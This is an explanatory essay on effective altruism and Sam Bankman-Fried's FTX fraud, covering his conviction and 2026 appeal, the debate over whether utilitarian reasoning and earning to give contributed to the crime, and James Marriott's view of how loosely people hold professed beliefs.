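# James Marriott on effective altruism after the FTX collapse

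## Effective altruism, the FTX collapse and James Marriott

Effective altruism is a movement that began around Oxford between about 2009 and 2011 and uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, became a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A New York jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. The collapse started an argument, in both newspapers and philosophy departments, about whether the movement's ideas had anything to do with the crime. James Marriott, who writes a column on society and ideas for The Times of London, has said more generally that people can be less committed to the beliefs they profess than columnists suppose, which bears on how far Bankman-Fried's philosophy explains what he did.

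### The ideas

Accounts of effective altruism usually start with "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that you must wade in, even though it will muddy your clothes. Singer explained this with the principle that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Distance makes no difference under this principle, so a child starving in Bengal (Singer was writing about the refugees there) has the same claim on you as the child in the pond. Most people in rich countries could help by giving up things that matter far less than a life. By this reasoning, giving to famine relief is a demanding duty, though most of us think of it as generous.

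Singer is a utilitarian, which means he believes the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. You don't have to be a utilitarian to accept his argument about the pond, since someone who also believes in rights and promises can agree that the child needs saving. You don't have to be one to accept effective altruism either. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, said that effective altruism could coherently limit what people may do to others for the sake of good results, but judged that the movement in practice is "something utilitarian-like".

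The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill added measurement to Singer's duty to give. Where the money goes matters enormously, because some charities achieve far more per pound than others. In 2009 they founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In a London Review of Books essay written during Bankman-Fried's trial, the novelist and financial writer John Lanchester reports the movement's estimate that saving one life costs $3,000 to $5,000.

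Some charitable projects may fail, so their cost per life saved can't be calculated as directly. For these, effective altruists use expected value, a tool from gambling and finance, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In Lanchester's deliberately extreme example, you have $25,000 to give. A reliable charity that saves a life for every $5,000 will save five people with it. A second project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all seven billion people on Earth. Seven billion multiplied by one billionth is seven, so the second project has an expected value of seven lives and ranks above the reliable charity, though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

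Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, draws much of its force from sums of this kind. Its proponents argue that future people count morally and, if humanity survives, could vastly outnumber people alive today, so even a slightly lower risk of extinction is worth a great deal. MacAskill made the case to a general readership in *What We Owe the Future*, which came out three months before FTX failed. The timing hurt longtermism's image in the press. A week after the bankruptcy, the Church Times' *Press* column (2022) mocked effective altruists for their devotion to "the perfectly imaginary billions of future lives". That was a caricature of the movement as a whole, which still spent much of its money on helping people alive today, for example with malaria nets.

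### Bankman-Fried and the movement

Earning to give means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. MacAskill argues for it by considering what would have happened without you. If you become a doctor in a poor country, you save lives, but another doctor would have taken the post if you hadn't, so you contribute only the difference between the lives you save and the lives they would have saved. If you become a banker and give your pay away, nearly everything you donate is extra, because the banker who would otherwise have had your job would probably have kept the money. If saving a life costs $5,000, donating $5 million over a career saves a thousand lives. (Lanchester writes of tens of thousands, which would take much more than $5 million.) People dispute whether the argument is sound and whether it encourages donors to excuse how they make the money.

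MacAskill suggested earning to give to Bankman-Fried in the autumn of 2012, when the latter was a twenty-year-old physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Lanchester, who follows Michael Lewis's biography *Going Infinite*, MacAskill emailed him unprompted, probably after noticing him on utilitarian message boards. The venture capital firm Sequoia, which had invested in FTX, gave a grander account in a profile that it removed from its website after the collapse. In the passages that the Church Times preserved, the two have lunch at a café outside Harvard Square, MacAskill urges "Earn to give", and Bankman-Fried immediately finds his purpose in life. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, in a passage that Daily Nous quotes, says that Bankman-Fried had been considering a career in animal welfare and that MacAskill persuaded him he could do more good by making money.

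Bankman-Fried's own recollection to Lewis is less dramatic. He said that what MacAskill told him "sort of seemed obviously right to me" and gave him something practical to do. This fits his history, since he was already a utilitarian when MacAskill gave him a career plan. His parents, both law professors at Stanford, were utilitarians, and he was writing about utilitarianism online before he had met anyone from the movement.

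Bankman-Fried followed the plan. From 2014 to 2017 he worked at Jane Street, a secretive and very profitable Wall Street trading firm, and gave away at least half of what he made, mostly to animal causes. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research to trade cryptocurrency. Effective altruists staffed it, and rich effective altruists lent it most of its early capital, which reached $170 million, at a 50 per cent rate of return. In 2018 most of its senior staff turned against him. Some thought he was dishonest, others that he was just a terrible manager. The lenders pulled out much of their money but left him in charge, and the staff who doubted him resigned. Alameda made $30 million that year, but after the investors' share, wages, severance and tax, Bankman-Fried had $1.5 million left to donate. He thought this was far too little, so he launched FTX in 2019 to make more.

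According to Lanchester, FTX's revenue grew from $20 million in 2019 to $100 million in 2020 and $1 billion in 2021, the year *Forbes* put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $22.5 billion. He was now among the movement's largest funders. He paid for work on pandemic prevention and other neglected causes, and in February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation opened the Future Fund, a longtermist grant-maker with MacAskill among its advisers. The fund had committed well over $100 million by the time the exchange failed.

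### The collapse

Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda, which were separate companies. Alameda traded on its own account. FTX ran a marketplace where customers deposited money, bought and sold cryptocurrencies, and borrowed to place larger bets. An exchange should keep its customers' assets safe, and Bankman-Fried publicly said that FTX did. The most authoritative account of what FTX did instead is by Barrington Parker (2026), a federal appeals judge in Manhattan, in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. Parker takes the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as appeal judges must after a conviction.

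Some customers' money never reached FTX. Gary Wang, who co-founded the exchange, testified that part of what people thought they were depositing there "went into Alameda's bank account instead". Bankman-Fried said this was because FTX had no dollar account of its own. Alameda could also draw on the exchange directly. It was FTX's main market maker, ready to buy and sell so that other customers always had someone to trade with, and a market maker can legitimately need some credit. But Wang told the jury that he and Bankman-Fried went much further, writing "special privileges" into FTX's code that let Alameda withdraw without limit against a $65 billion credit line. Investors had valued FTX itself at $32 billion, about half that amount. Customers' money went into unrelated investments, political donations, property and high living, and it covered Alameda's losses.

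The arrangement relied heavily on FTT, a token FTX had created. Holders were entitled to a third of the exchange's revenue, so FTT behaved rather like a share in the company. The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged in a complaint that FTX gave Alameda its FTT for nothing and that Alameda then used the tokens as collateral for loans from outside lenders. It also alleged that Caroline Ellison, who came to run Alameda, used automated purchases to push up the token's price on Bankman-Fried's instructions. A higher price made the collateral look more valuable and let Alameda borrow more. Alameda's loans therefore depended on a token whose value depended on confidence in FTX, while FTX's ability to repay its customers depended on Alameda.

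In May 2022 cryptocurrency prices plunged and Alameda's lenders demanded billions of dollars back. (Parker dates the crash to late summer, but by his own figures Alameda's net assets had already fallen from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to around $10 billion in June, which fits the SEC's date of May better.) Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. FTX's customers were now bearing Alameda's losses without knowing it.

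On 2 November, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers started to withdraw their money. Binance, a larger rival exchange, announced that it would sell its FTT, and the token's price collapsed. Each fall shrank Alameda's assets further and gave more customers a reason to withdraw. Bankman-Fried tweeted "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." He deleted the tweet once Alameda's net worth had dropped, by his later testimony, from close to $10 billion to just above zero. On 11 November, FTX replaced him as chief executive and filed for bankruptcy because it could not pay the customers who wanted their money.

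Bankman-Fried still calls the collapse a run on the bank. A run can ruin an honest bank, because banks openly lend out what people deposit. FTX had told its customers that it did not lend out their deposits, and if that had been true, it could have met every withdrawal.

Estimates of the missing money varied by source and date. Early press figures were too high. The Church Times reported that Bankman-Fried had mislaid $34 billion, which is closer to the paper value of his company than to the amount customers had deposited. In December 2022 the commodities regulator, the CFTC (2022), put the missing deposits at over $8 billion. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, later used about the same figure for customer losses and added $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The total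 is roughly $11 billion.

### The case in the courts

Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried in December 2022. Ellison, Wang and FTX's head of engineering, Nishad Singh, testified against him at a four-week trial. In November 2023 the jury found him guilty on seven counts: two of wire fraud, two of conspiring to commit wire fraud, and one each of conspiring to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

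On appeal Bankman-Fried argued that the jury should have heard more about the value of what he had bought. He said his investments were sound and that, given time, everyone would have got their money back. On 12 June 2026 Parker and two other judges rejected this and upheld the conviction. They relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 case in which the Supreme Court held that deceiving people into handing over money is fraud even if the person deceiving them doesn't mean to leave them poorer. Customers were victims from the moment their deposits went to Alameda, however firmly Bankman-Fried believed he would return them. The legal rule resembles what philosophers call a side constraint, which holds even when breaking it seems to do more good. The odds of Bankman-Fried's bet didn't matter, because the customers hadn't agreed to it.

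Many FTX customers have had their money back, in a sense. By the summer of 2026 the bankruptcy estate had scheduled payments bringing the total to 105 per cent of approved customer claims, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). But the estate values each claim at the prices of 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the market, so somebody who had a bitcoin on FTX gets its value that day in cash and misses the rise since. Some claims remain in dispute.

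Bankman-Fried has applied to President Trump for a pardon, as The Straits Times reported in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). On 10 September 2026 he also asked the Supreme Court to take his case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asks in his petition whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether so large a forfeiture is constitutional. In late October the court's docket listed a government response due on 16 November and no date for a decision.

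### James Marriott

Marriott grew up in Newcastle upon Tyne, the son of an English teacher, and read English at Lincoln College, Oxford. He told the student newspaper Cherwell in *'We're hurtling into a new era'* (2026) that he had wanted to be a poet, but went to work for the London rare book dealer Bernard Quaritch and wrote reviews for small outlets until the literary editor of The Times took him on. He now writes a column there on society and ideas, reviews books and podcasts, and publishes a newsletter, Cultural Capital. His best-known piece is a newsletter essay on the decline of reading, *The dawn of the post-literate society* (2025), which he expanded into a book, *The New Dark Ages*, published in September 2026. In it he argues that democracy and science depend on habits of thought that people learn from print, and that smartphones are destroying those habits. A British musician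 and YouTuber is also called James Marriott, and Penguin Random House's *James Marriott* page puts the columnist's biography above a list of books from the left-wing publisher Verso. Those books are almost certainly by a namesake, since The Bookseller, in *James Marriott's new book confronts the reality of the reading crisis* (2026), calls *The New Dark Ages* his debut. Although Marriott makes his living from ideas, he is doubtful about how much they influence people. He told Cherwell that columnists can "overestimate how committed people are" to the beliefs they profess, and that people often adopt beliefs for status and to fit in with their group.

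## Whether moral calculation and earning to give led to the fraud

People who say that effective altruism helped cause the fraud can mean three things, and they often switch between them. They may mean that the theory permits fraud, so that a consistent believer would sometimes have to approve of it. They may mean that the theory motivated this fraud, and that Bankman-Fried took his customers' money because he thought it would do more good in his hands. Or they may mean that the theory makes fraud more likely in general, by weakening a reluctance to lie and steal that most people never question. Philosophers can debate the first claim without knowing anything about FTX. The second depends on testimony from witnesses. The third should rest on a comparison between effective altruists and other people with similar jobs and temptations, but the critics mostly rely on this one case.

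### The doctor and the banker

Sophie McBain's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (New Statesman, 2023) illustrates MacAskill's career advice with numbers. A doctor in a poor country who performs life-saving surgery ten times a week saves about 500 people a year. A banker who donates enough to pay ten such doctors saves 5,000. The gap widens once you account for the other doctor who would have taken the job anyway.

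These numbers are generous. If each doctor costs, say, $50,000 a year, the banker is saving lives at $100 each, when the movement's own estimate is $3,000 to $5,000. The argument also works only if hospitals are short of money rather than surgeons. Ten more salaries put ten more surgeons to work if trained surgeons are waiting for jobs that hospitals can't afford to fund. But if surgeons are scarce, the salaries may just move ten of them from one hospital to another, and the student would have done more good by becoming a surgeon.

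The sum also leaves out whatever harm the banker does at work. Kenan Malik (2023), in *Ineffective Altruism*, discusses MacAskill's example of a trader whose wheat speculation disrupts the livelihoods of the global poor. MacAskill called this "morally controversial" but thought it could be "ethically preferable" to a career that paid less. Malik finds it abhorrent to applaud work that could make the poor poorer on the grounds that it funds help for them. If the trader's donations save 1,000 people and the price swings kill 100, the net gain is 900 lives, but the 100 who died never agreed to the exchange.

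A defender can reply that the deaths would have happened anyway, because somebody else would have placed the same trades. Malik notes that Singer has used this reasoning to argue that, judged strictly by consequences, some Auschwitz guards may not have acted wrongly, because more brutal men might have replaced them. A scammer, Malik adds, could likewise plead that he gave more to charity than the next scammer would have. MacAskill rules out "reprehensible careers" such as hitman, concentration camp guard or child trafficker, but Malik can't see what justifies this exclusion if the calculation favours such a career.

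Side constraints would entitle him to do so. Calum Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, counts "do no harm" among the constraints that effective altruism recognises. The replacement argument also fails on its own terms in Bankman-Fried's case. If he had turned down Jane Street, another trader would have taken the job. But he founded Alameda and FTX himself, and nobody else was ready to move the same customers' deposits from FTX to Alameda. The harm, like the donations MacAskill wanted, would not have happened otherwise.

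80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded in 2011, had presented Bankman-Fried on its podcast as a good example of someone ambitiously pursuing a high-impact career. On 17 November 2022 it added a notice to the transcript: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." The charity continued to offer earning to give as an option. The following month, Singer described it in Project Syndicate's *Has the FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism?* as one of a range of options on the charity's website.

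### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried thought that giving his money away was a reason to gamble more. Most people value their second million less than their first, which makes them cautious about staking the first to win the second. As McBain recounts, he told interviewers that this stops being true when you're doing good. If $5,000 saves a life, the second million saves 200 people, just as the first did, so a donor should care only about the expected total. (This holds only up to a point. A donor rich enough to fill the best charities' budgets will save fewer people with each further million, and Bankman-Fried may have been getting that rich.)

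Suppose a bet has a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything you have and a 49 per cent chance of wiping it out. If you start with 1, the expected value after one round is 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, a gain of 2 per cent. After ten rounds of staking everything, the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. But you have something left only if you win all ten rounds, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, which is about 0.12 per cent, or one in 840. All of the expected value comes from that one outcome, in which you end up with 1,024 times what you started with.

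Someone who maximises expected value will keep betting, because each round has an expected gain of 2 per cent, and will eventually lose everything. A gambler following the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for growing money over many bets, would stake only 2 per cent of their money each time.

The economist Tyler Cowen put almost exactly this bet to Bankman-Fried in early 2022, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried had already agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian of Jeremy Bentham's kind. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging a gamble by its expected value alone. Cowen offered him a 51 per cent chance of a second Earth against a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep on playing. Bankman-Fried said he would, "with one caveat", which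 was that the two Earths mustn't interact. If people from the first would eventually have colonised the second anyway, getting it now might not double the value. Cowen then brought up the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a game with an infinite expected payoff that almost nobody would pay much to play, and asked whether Bankman-Fried wouldn't gamble himself into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried said not necessarily, because he might gamble his way into "an enormously valuable existence".

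Cowen then asked Bankman-Fried whether utilitarianism had any implications he couldn't accept. He named none, though he admitted that the mathematics gets nasty with infinite amounts of happiness. When discussing the Earth game, he questioned whether the second planet was worth as much as the first and how anyone would know the offer was real. He didn't bring up the billions of other people who, much like FTX's customers, would be in the bet without having agreed to it.

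Ellison told the jury about a similar conversation. In the courtroom notes that Cowen's blog reproduced, in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023), she says he was willing to flip a coin and destroy the world, "as long as a win would make it twice as good". With a fair coin that isn't even a good bet by his own standard, because half of two is one, which is what you started with. (One of them may have been speaking loosely.)

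Neither conversation was about stealing. You can be risk-neutral and honest, as long as you stake only what is yours. Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk better explains why Alameda borrowed and gambled so heavily, and so came to need billions of dollars quickly, than it explains the theft.

### Whether the theory permits fraud

Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, links the fraud to effective altruism's moral reasoning. In Dorf on Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism*, he traces effective altruism to act-utilitarianism, which judges each act separately by its results, so that the ends justify the means. On this view, the lying and stealing at Bankman-Fried's companies were a feature, and "the only bug was getting caught". But Dorf thinks there is much to be said for getting the most out of a charitable budget. He objects instead to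 earning to give, especially when the earning involves burning fossil fuels to mine Bitcoin. He also admits that a certain kind of utilitarian could respond to FTX by hoping that the next person to try the same thing succeeds.

Singer agrees with more of this than you might expect. In his Project Syndicate essay, he argues that ends sometimes justify means. Immanuel Kant held that you mustn't lie even to a murderer looking for his victim, and Singer answers that we honour the people who lied to the Gestapo. His other example is Booker T. Washington, the Black American educator, who let wealthy white donors believe that his institute in Alabama trained its students only for trades, farming and domestic service. One of the donors was actually paying for a young woman to study philosophy, politics and rhetoric. Singer thinks this deception was justified because the students would otherwise have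 had no such education. It's an odd example a month after FTX failed, since Washington also raised money by misleading donors about where it went.

Singer criticizes Bankman-Fried because his alleged deception was unnecessary and because "dishonesty is inherently risky". It endangered his fortune, his freedom and the causes he meant to support. This is a sound reason not to steal, but a rather weak one, because it depends on how likely the dishonesty is to be discovered. Dorf could say that this is his own point about getting caught, stated more politely.

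A better utilitarian argument is that people estimate those odds badly. Naive utilitarianism means acting on a direct estimate of consequences while ignoring error, trust and the indirect costs of breaking moral rules. A trader might think he can secretly borrow $8 billion of deposits, make $2 billion for charity and put the deposits back. If he gives himself a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of losing all the deposits, his expected gain, in billions, is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. But he breaks even at 80 per cent, and if his real chance is 75 per cent, he should expect to lose half a billion. A little overconfidence can therefore make the theft look worthwhile when it isn't. He also hasn't counted the damage to other people's trust, and nobody can correct his arithmetic because he has to keep it secret. A utilitarian who knows that people in this position tend to overestimate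 their chances may do best to follow a flat rule against stealing, without calculating the expected gain.

MacAskill said after the collapse that effective altruism had such rules all along. McBain quotes him insisting on integrity, honesty and "the respect of common-sense moral constraints". If MacAskill means side constraints, they go further than the utilitarian's flat rule, because they forbid the theft even if the trader's 90 per cent is accurate. Malik thinks effective altruists who reject fraud on such grounds show that there is more to morality than adding up numbers. He's right, but effective altruists needn't have denied it. They can seek to do the most good within side constraints, without having to permit fraud in some possible case as a pure act-utilitarian must.

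### Whether it motivated Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried knew the utilitarian case for firm rules and, if Ellison told the truth, he rejected it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’* reports her testimony that he thought the ways people try to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" under utilitarianism "didn't work". She said the only thing that mattered to him morally was maximising utility. According to Weiss (2023), in *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, she explained this to the jury as the greatest good for the greatest number "of people or beings".

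Yet he lived by one such rule. He told Cowen that he had spent six months trying to become a vegetarian by deciding at each meal, when he would think for four minutes and then get a steak and cheese sandwich. He succeeded only when he ruled out meat altogether. He had no objection in principle to eating animals that had lived happily, but it was too much effort to work out at the dinner table which ones had, so he ate none. Much the same argument supports a flat rule against stealing, but he apparently didn't see that.

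At Sam Bankman-Fried's sentencing, his lawyer, Marc Mukasey, said that he had no malice in his heart and "makes decisions with math in his head", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024). Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports the answer of the prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, that Bankman-Fried would commit fraud again if he thought the mathematics justified it.

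Kaplan, the judge, agreed that Bankman-Fried had been "betting on expected value", but thought he had weighed large gains against the risk of getting caught. DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* quotes Kaplan as saying that Bankman-Fried "knew it was wrong" and regretted only making a very bad bet on that risk. Kaplan's explanation doesn't require altruism, since a selfish thief would also weigh the gains against the risk.

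Some of the other evidence also suggests that philosophy didn't lead to the fraud. The appeal judges, whom Neumeister quotes, wrote that Bankman-Fried used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank". The political contributions and investments could have been part of a long-range plan to do good, but the property is harder to explain that way. Singer pointed out that the fund for effective altruist causes had distributed $132 million by June 2022, less than 1 per cent of Bankman-Fried's supposed wealth, though someone who sincerely meant to give later would have had the same record. Futurism, a technology news site, recalls him admitting that the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". But Kaplan found that he had repeatedly lied under oath, so his statements about his own sincerity are weak evidence either way.

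Dorf believes that Bankman-Fried was a genuine effective altruist throughout and broke the law out of zeal. His years of giving at Jane Street make his sincerity plausible but don't explain why he took the deposits. In June 2022 he was using them to repay Alameda's lenders, and a founder with no philosophy might have done the same to save his company. Marriott's view that people are less committed to their professed beliefs than columnists suppose fits this explanation better than Dorf's, though Marriott was talking about people in general, not Bankman-Fried in particular. Most likely, Bankman-Fried's immediate aim was to keep Alameda from failing, while utilitarianism made him willing to take more risk and gave him an answer to his scruples.

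### Whether it makes fraud more likely

Ellison is the best witness for the claim that the ideas change people. She testified that Bankman-Fried's outlook "made me more willing to do things like lie or steal over time" (quoted in Katersky, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*). When she joined Alameda, she wouldn't have believed that she would send its lenders false balance sheets. But she had pleaded guilty and had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. Bankman-Fried was also her boss and on-and-off boyfriend, so it's hard to separate the philosophy's influence on her from his own.

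Stephen Bush, a columnist at the Financial Times, made a narrower complaint. According to the Church Times, he accepted that effective altruists were trying to do good but criticised them for thinking that they could, and must, fit moral choices onto a spreadsheet. He wanted more attention to "what we know works, rather than what we think might". Effective altruists who pay for malaria nets could agree, since they choose nets based on evidence that the nets work.

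Bush's complaint has more force against longtermism. By MacAskill's estimates, as McBain reports them, $100 given to an anti-malaria charity saves 0.025 lives (or one for every $4,000), while $100 spent on preparing for pandemics could add 200 million future people. The figure for pandemics is eight billion times larger. Even if it's a million times too high, the corrected figure is still 8,000 times larger than the one for malaria. The computer scientist Vaden Masrani objected that "made-up numbers" like these could eliminate the funding for any charitable cause. They could override scruples just as easily, because the savings of FTX's customers seem trivial compared with 200 million people for every $100. This doesn't establish whether Bankman-Fried ever made such a calculation about FTX.

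Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, also attacked the more cautious kind of giving. His essay in Wired after the sentencing proposed to put Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial", and *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser 2024) describes the exchange that followed. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, took Wenar to be arguing that the charities recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, do harm as well as good, and that nobody can be sure in advance which effects they will have. Pettigrew replied that neither point is a reason to stop giving. Most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so donors who give only close to home "abandon those with the greatest need".

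Schliesser thinks Pettigrew left out Wenar's argument that aid predictably benefits the people who make careers in it and distorts local power. He adds that South Korea grew rich within a generation without much help from foreign charity. These are serious questions about aid, but they don't depend on whether FTX was honest. Schliesser also worries that the business opportunities people pursue in order to give may themselves leave the world's poorest worse off, which is more relevant to the fraud.

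In *In defence of effective altruism*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2023), argues that rejecting an idea because someone bad believes it is the worst kind of ad hominem argument. He defends the idea separately from the movement. He says a highly paid professional who wants to feed the hungry should work and donate the pay instead of volunteering in a soup kitchen, and that this doesn't suggest "stealing money to buy an island in the Bahamas". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Bankman-Fried's crimes refute effective altruism. It doesn't answer the worry that the idea makes such crimes more likely, because a true idea can still be dangerous when the wrong people act on it.

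MacAskill has conceded some of that worry. In the November 2022 statement that Carmichael reproduces, he wrote that people inside and outside the movement had worried about harmful misuse of its ideas. He had thought these worries "speculative and unlikely", though worth taking seriously, and he added, "I was probably wrong." No one knows how much more likely the ideas make fraud. Giving What We Can had more than 8,200 members in 2023, and one conviction and a few guilty pleas are far too few to calculate a rate from. But effective altruists in particular can't dismiss a small probability of a very large loss.

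Singer defended the movement again in October 2026, this time against the Trump administration. In a post on his newsletter, bylined Jamil (2026), *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, he writes that donors guided by evaluators such as GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. That is roughly $4,100 a life, in line with the movement's usual estimate. These figures are a good reason to keep giving to those charities, but they couldn't settle the argument about FTX, which the post doesn't mention. Setting them against the $8 billion that FTX's customers lost would mean treating the good done by other people's donations as making up for the harm to the fraud's victims, which is the kind of calculation Malik objects to.

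## Elite culture as an explanation of the scandal

Some critics blame the people around Bankman-Fried more than their moral theory. In these critics' view, a small circle of clever young graduates thought they had little to learn from their elders, and stopped asking questions once one of them was rich. This could also explain why people who had never read Bentham trusted Bankman-Fried.

### Books and Shakespeare

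Bankman-Fried told a journalist who mentioned being addicted to reading, "I would never read a book." He said anyone who had written one had messed up, because it "should have been a six-paragraph blog post". The columnist Molly Roberts, in *Sam Bankman-Fried doesn't read. That tells us everything*, took this as a clue to the FTX scandal. In her view, he cared only about what he could take away from a book, and he treated business the same way. She says a summary may be enough for the history of securities regulation, but someone who knows only that Elizabeth Bennet marries Mr Darcy has missed most of *Pride and Prejudice*. Roberts more or less admits that many honest people never read novels, and she ends up blaming earning to give and longtermism. His attitude to books therefore mainly illustrates the familiar argument about ends and means.

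Bankman-Fried had been just as brisk with Shakespeare. In 2012, when he was about twenty, he argued in a blog post called "The Fetishization of the Old" that Shakespeare was unlikely to be the greatest writer. The blogger Matt Rickard, in *Black Swan by Shakespeare*, quotes the main passage. Perhaps ten million people could read when Shakespeare was writing, Bankman-Fried estimated, and upwards of a billion can in the Western world today. So what were the odds that the greatest writer was born in 1564? He felt he hardly needed to discuss the plays, because "the Bayesian priors are pretty damning". (A prior is the probability you give something before you look at the evidence.)

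Bankman-Fried's arithmetic is correct as far as it goes. If every literate person has the same chance of being the greatest writer, the odds are 100 to 1 that the greatest writer is among the modern billion rather than the earlier ten million. But each of those billion people has only about a one in a billion chance, and so did Shakespeare. The population sizes therefore don't matter when you compare him with a particular modern novelist. You have to read them both to choose, but Bankman-Fried stopped at the prior probability. Rickard answers that unlikely things sometimes happen, which is true but concedes more than necessary.

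Bankman-Fried's sum does support a weaker claim, that somebody alive today is probably as talented as Shakespeare. If talent is spread evenly, there should be about a hundred such people. The critic Henry Oliver, in *Thoughts on Shakespeare and Sam Bankman-Fried*, asks where they are. He suggests that film has taken the place the novel once had, and that we may be slow to recognise them, since Shakespeare waited a century for his full reputation. Oliver also thinks Shakespeare became the English Homer partly because nobody else already was. If so, Shakespeare owes some of his standing to coming first, and Bankman-Fried is partly right. The American commentator Richard Hanania, in *Shakespeare is Fake*, thought the argument very good and complained that people answered it only by appealing to authority. It is still a bad argument, though he is right that outrage doesn't refute it.

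Disliking Shakespeare is no sign of bad character, and Oliver points out that Tolstoy and Voltaire disliked him too. Oliver objects to the method, which reminds him of John Stuart Mill's complaint that Bentham "failed in drawing light from other minds". He sees the same "philosophical narrowness" in many effective altruists, though not all. But Mill criticized Bentham while remaining a utilitarian himself, so you can hold the theory without being narrow.

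*You Know Who Had Sam Bankman-Fried's Number?*, by Timothy Noah in The New Republic, compares the scandal to Dickens's *Hard Times* (1854). The novel satirises utilitarianism through Thomas Gradgrind, who brings up his children on facts and calculation. Noah casts Bankman-Fried's father as Gradgrind. Gradgrind's son Tom robs a bank to pay his debts and nearly frames an innocent man, which resembles Bankman-Fried's use of FTX deposits to repay Alameda's lenders. But Tom hates his father's philosophy, whereas Bankman-Fried, as Noah admits, embraced his. The novel's real convert is Gradgrind's star pupil, Bitzer, who, when Gradgrind asks whether he has a heart, replies that his blood couldn't circulate without one. Noah also sees Bankman-Fried in Bitzer, but Bitzer catches the thief, because he wants Tom's job. If the plot were evidence about who commits fraud, it would implicate the child who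 never believed in the philosophy.

Bankman-Fried's boast that he didn't read seems to explain little of the scandal, though Marriott's case for print in *The New Dark Ages* might suggest otherwise. Some of the people who trusted Bankman-Fried most were philosophers, who read and write for a living. The inherited learning he most needed was bookkeeping, which his own staff could have taught him.

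### The warnings

Bankman-Fried's colleagues at Alameda did try to teach him. According to TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, the early staff had no clear record of their trades and didn't know how much money they had. Bankman-Fried kept the firm's own funds and its trading capital in a single pool. In April 2018, a year before he launched FTX, four executives confronted him at the office in Berkeley. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out. He walked out without speaking and refused the next day. All four resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

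One of the four was Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder and a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity MacAskill co-founded. She and others warned MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Naia Bouscal, an Alameda engineer and a close friend of Mac Aulay's, told TIME that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side". Someone else wrote, in an email that TIME's reporters saw, that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board in 2019, and the Centre wouldn't explain why.

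Much of this comes from anonymous former colleagues, and MacAskill declined to answer detailed questions while an independent investigation was under way. But TIME's reporters also had documents from the period, and Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had reported the dispute a week after the bankruptcy.

One person who had worked with MacAskill attributed the leaders' tolerance to greed. If Bankman-Fried hadn't been so rich, this person said, "nobody would have given him another chance". Greed explains their tolerance better in 2022 than in 2018, when MacAskill first heard the complaints. Alameda was in turmoil then, and Bankman-Fried ended the year with little to give away. Friendship and a reputation for brilliance probably protected him more than money did. Some of the leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her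 time at the Centre.

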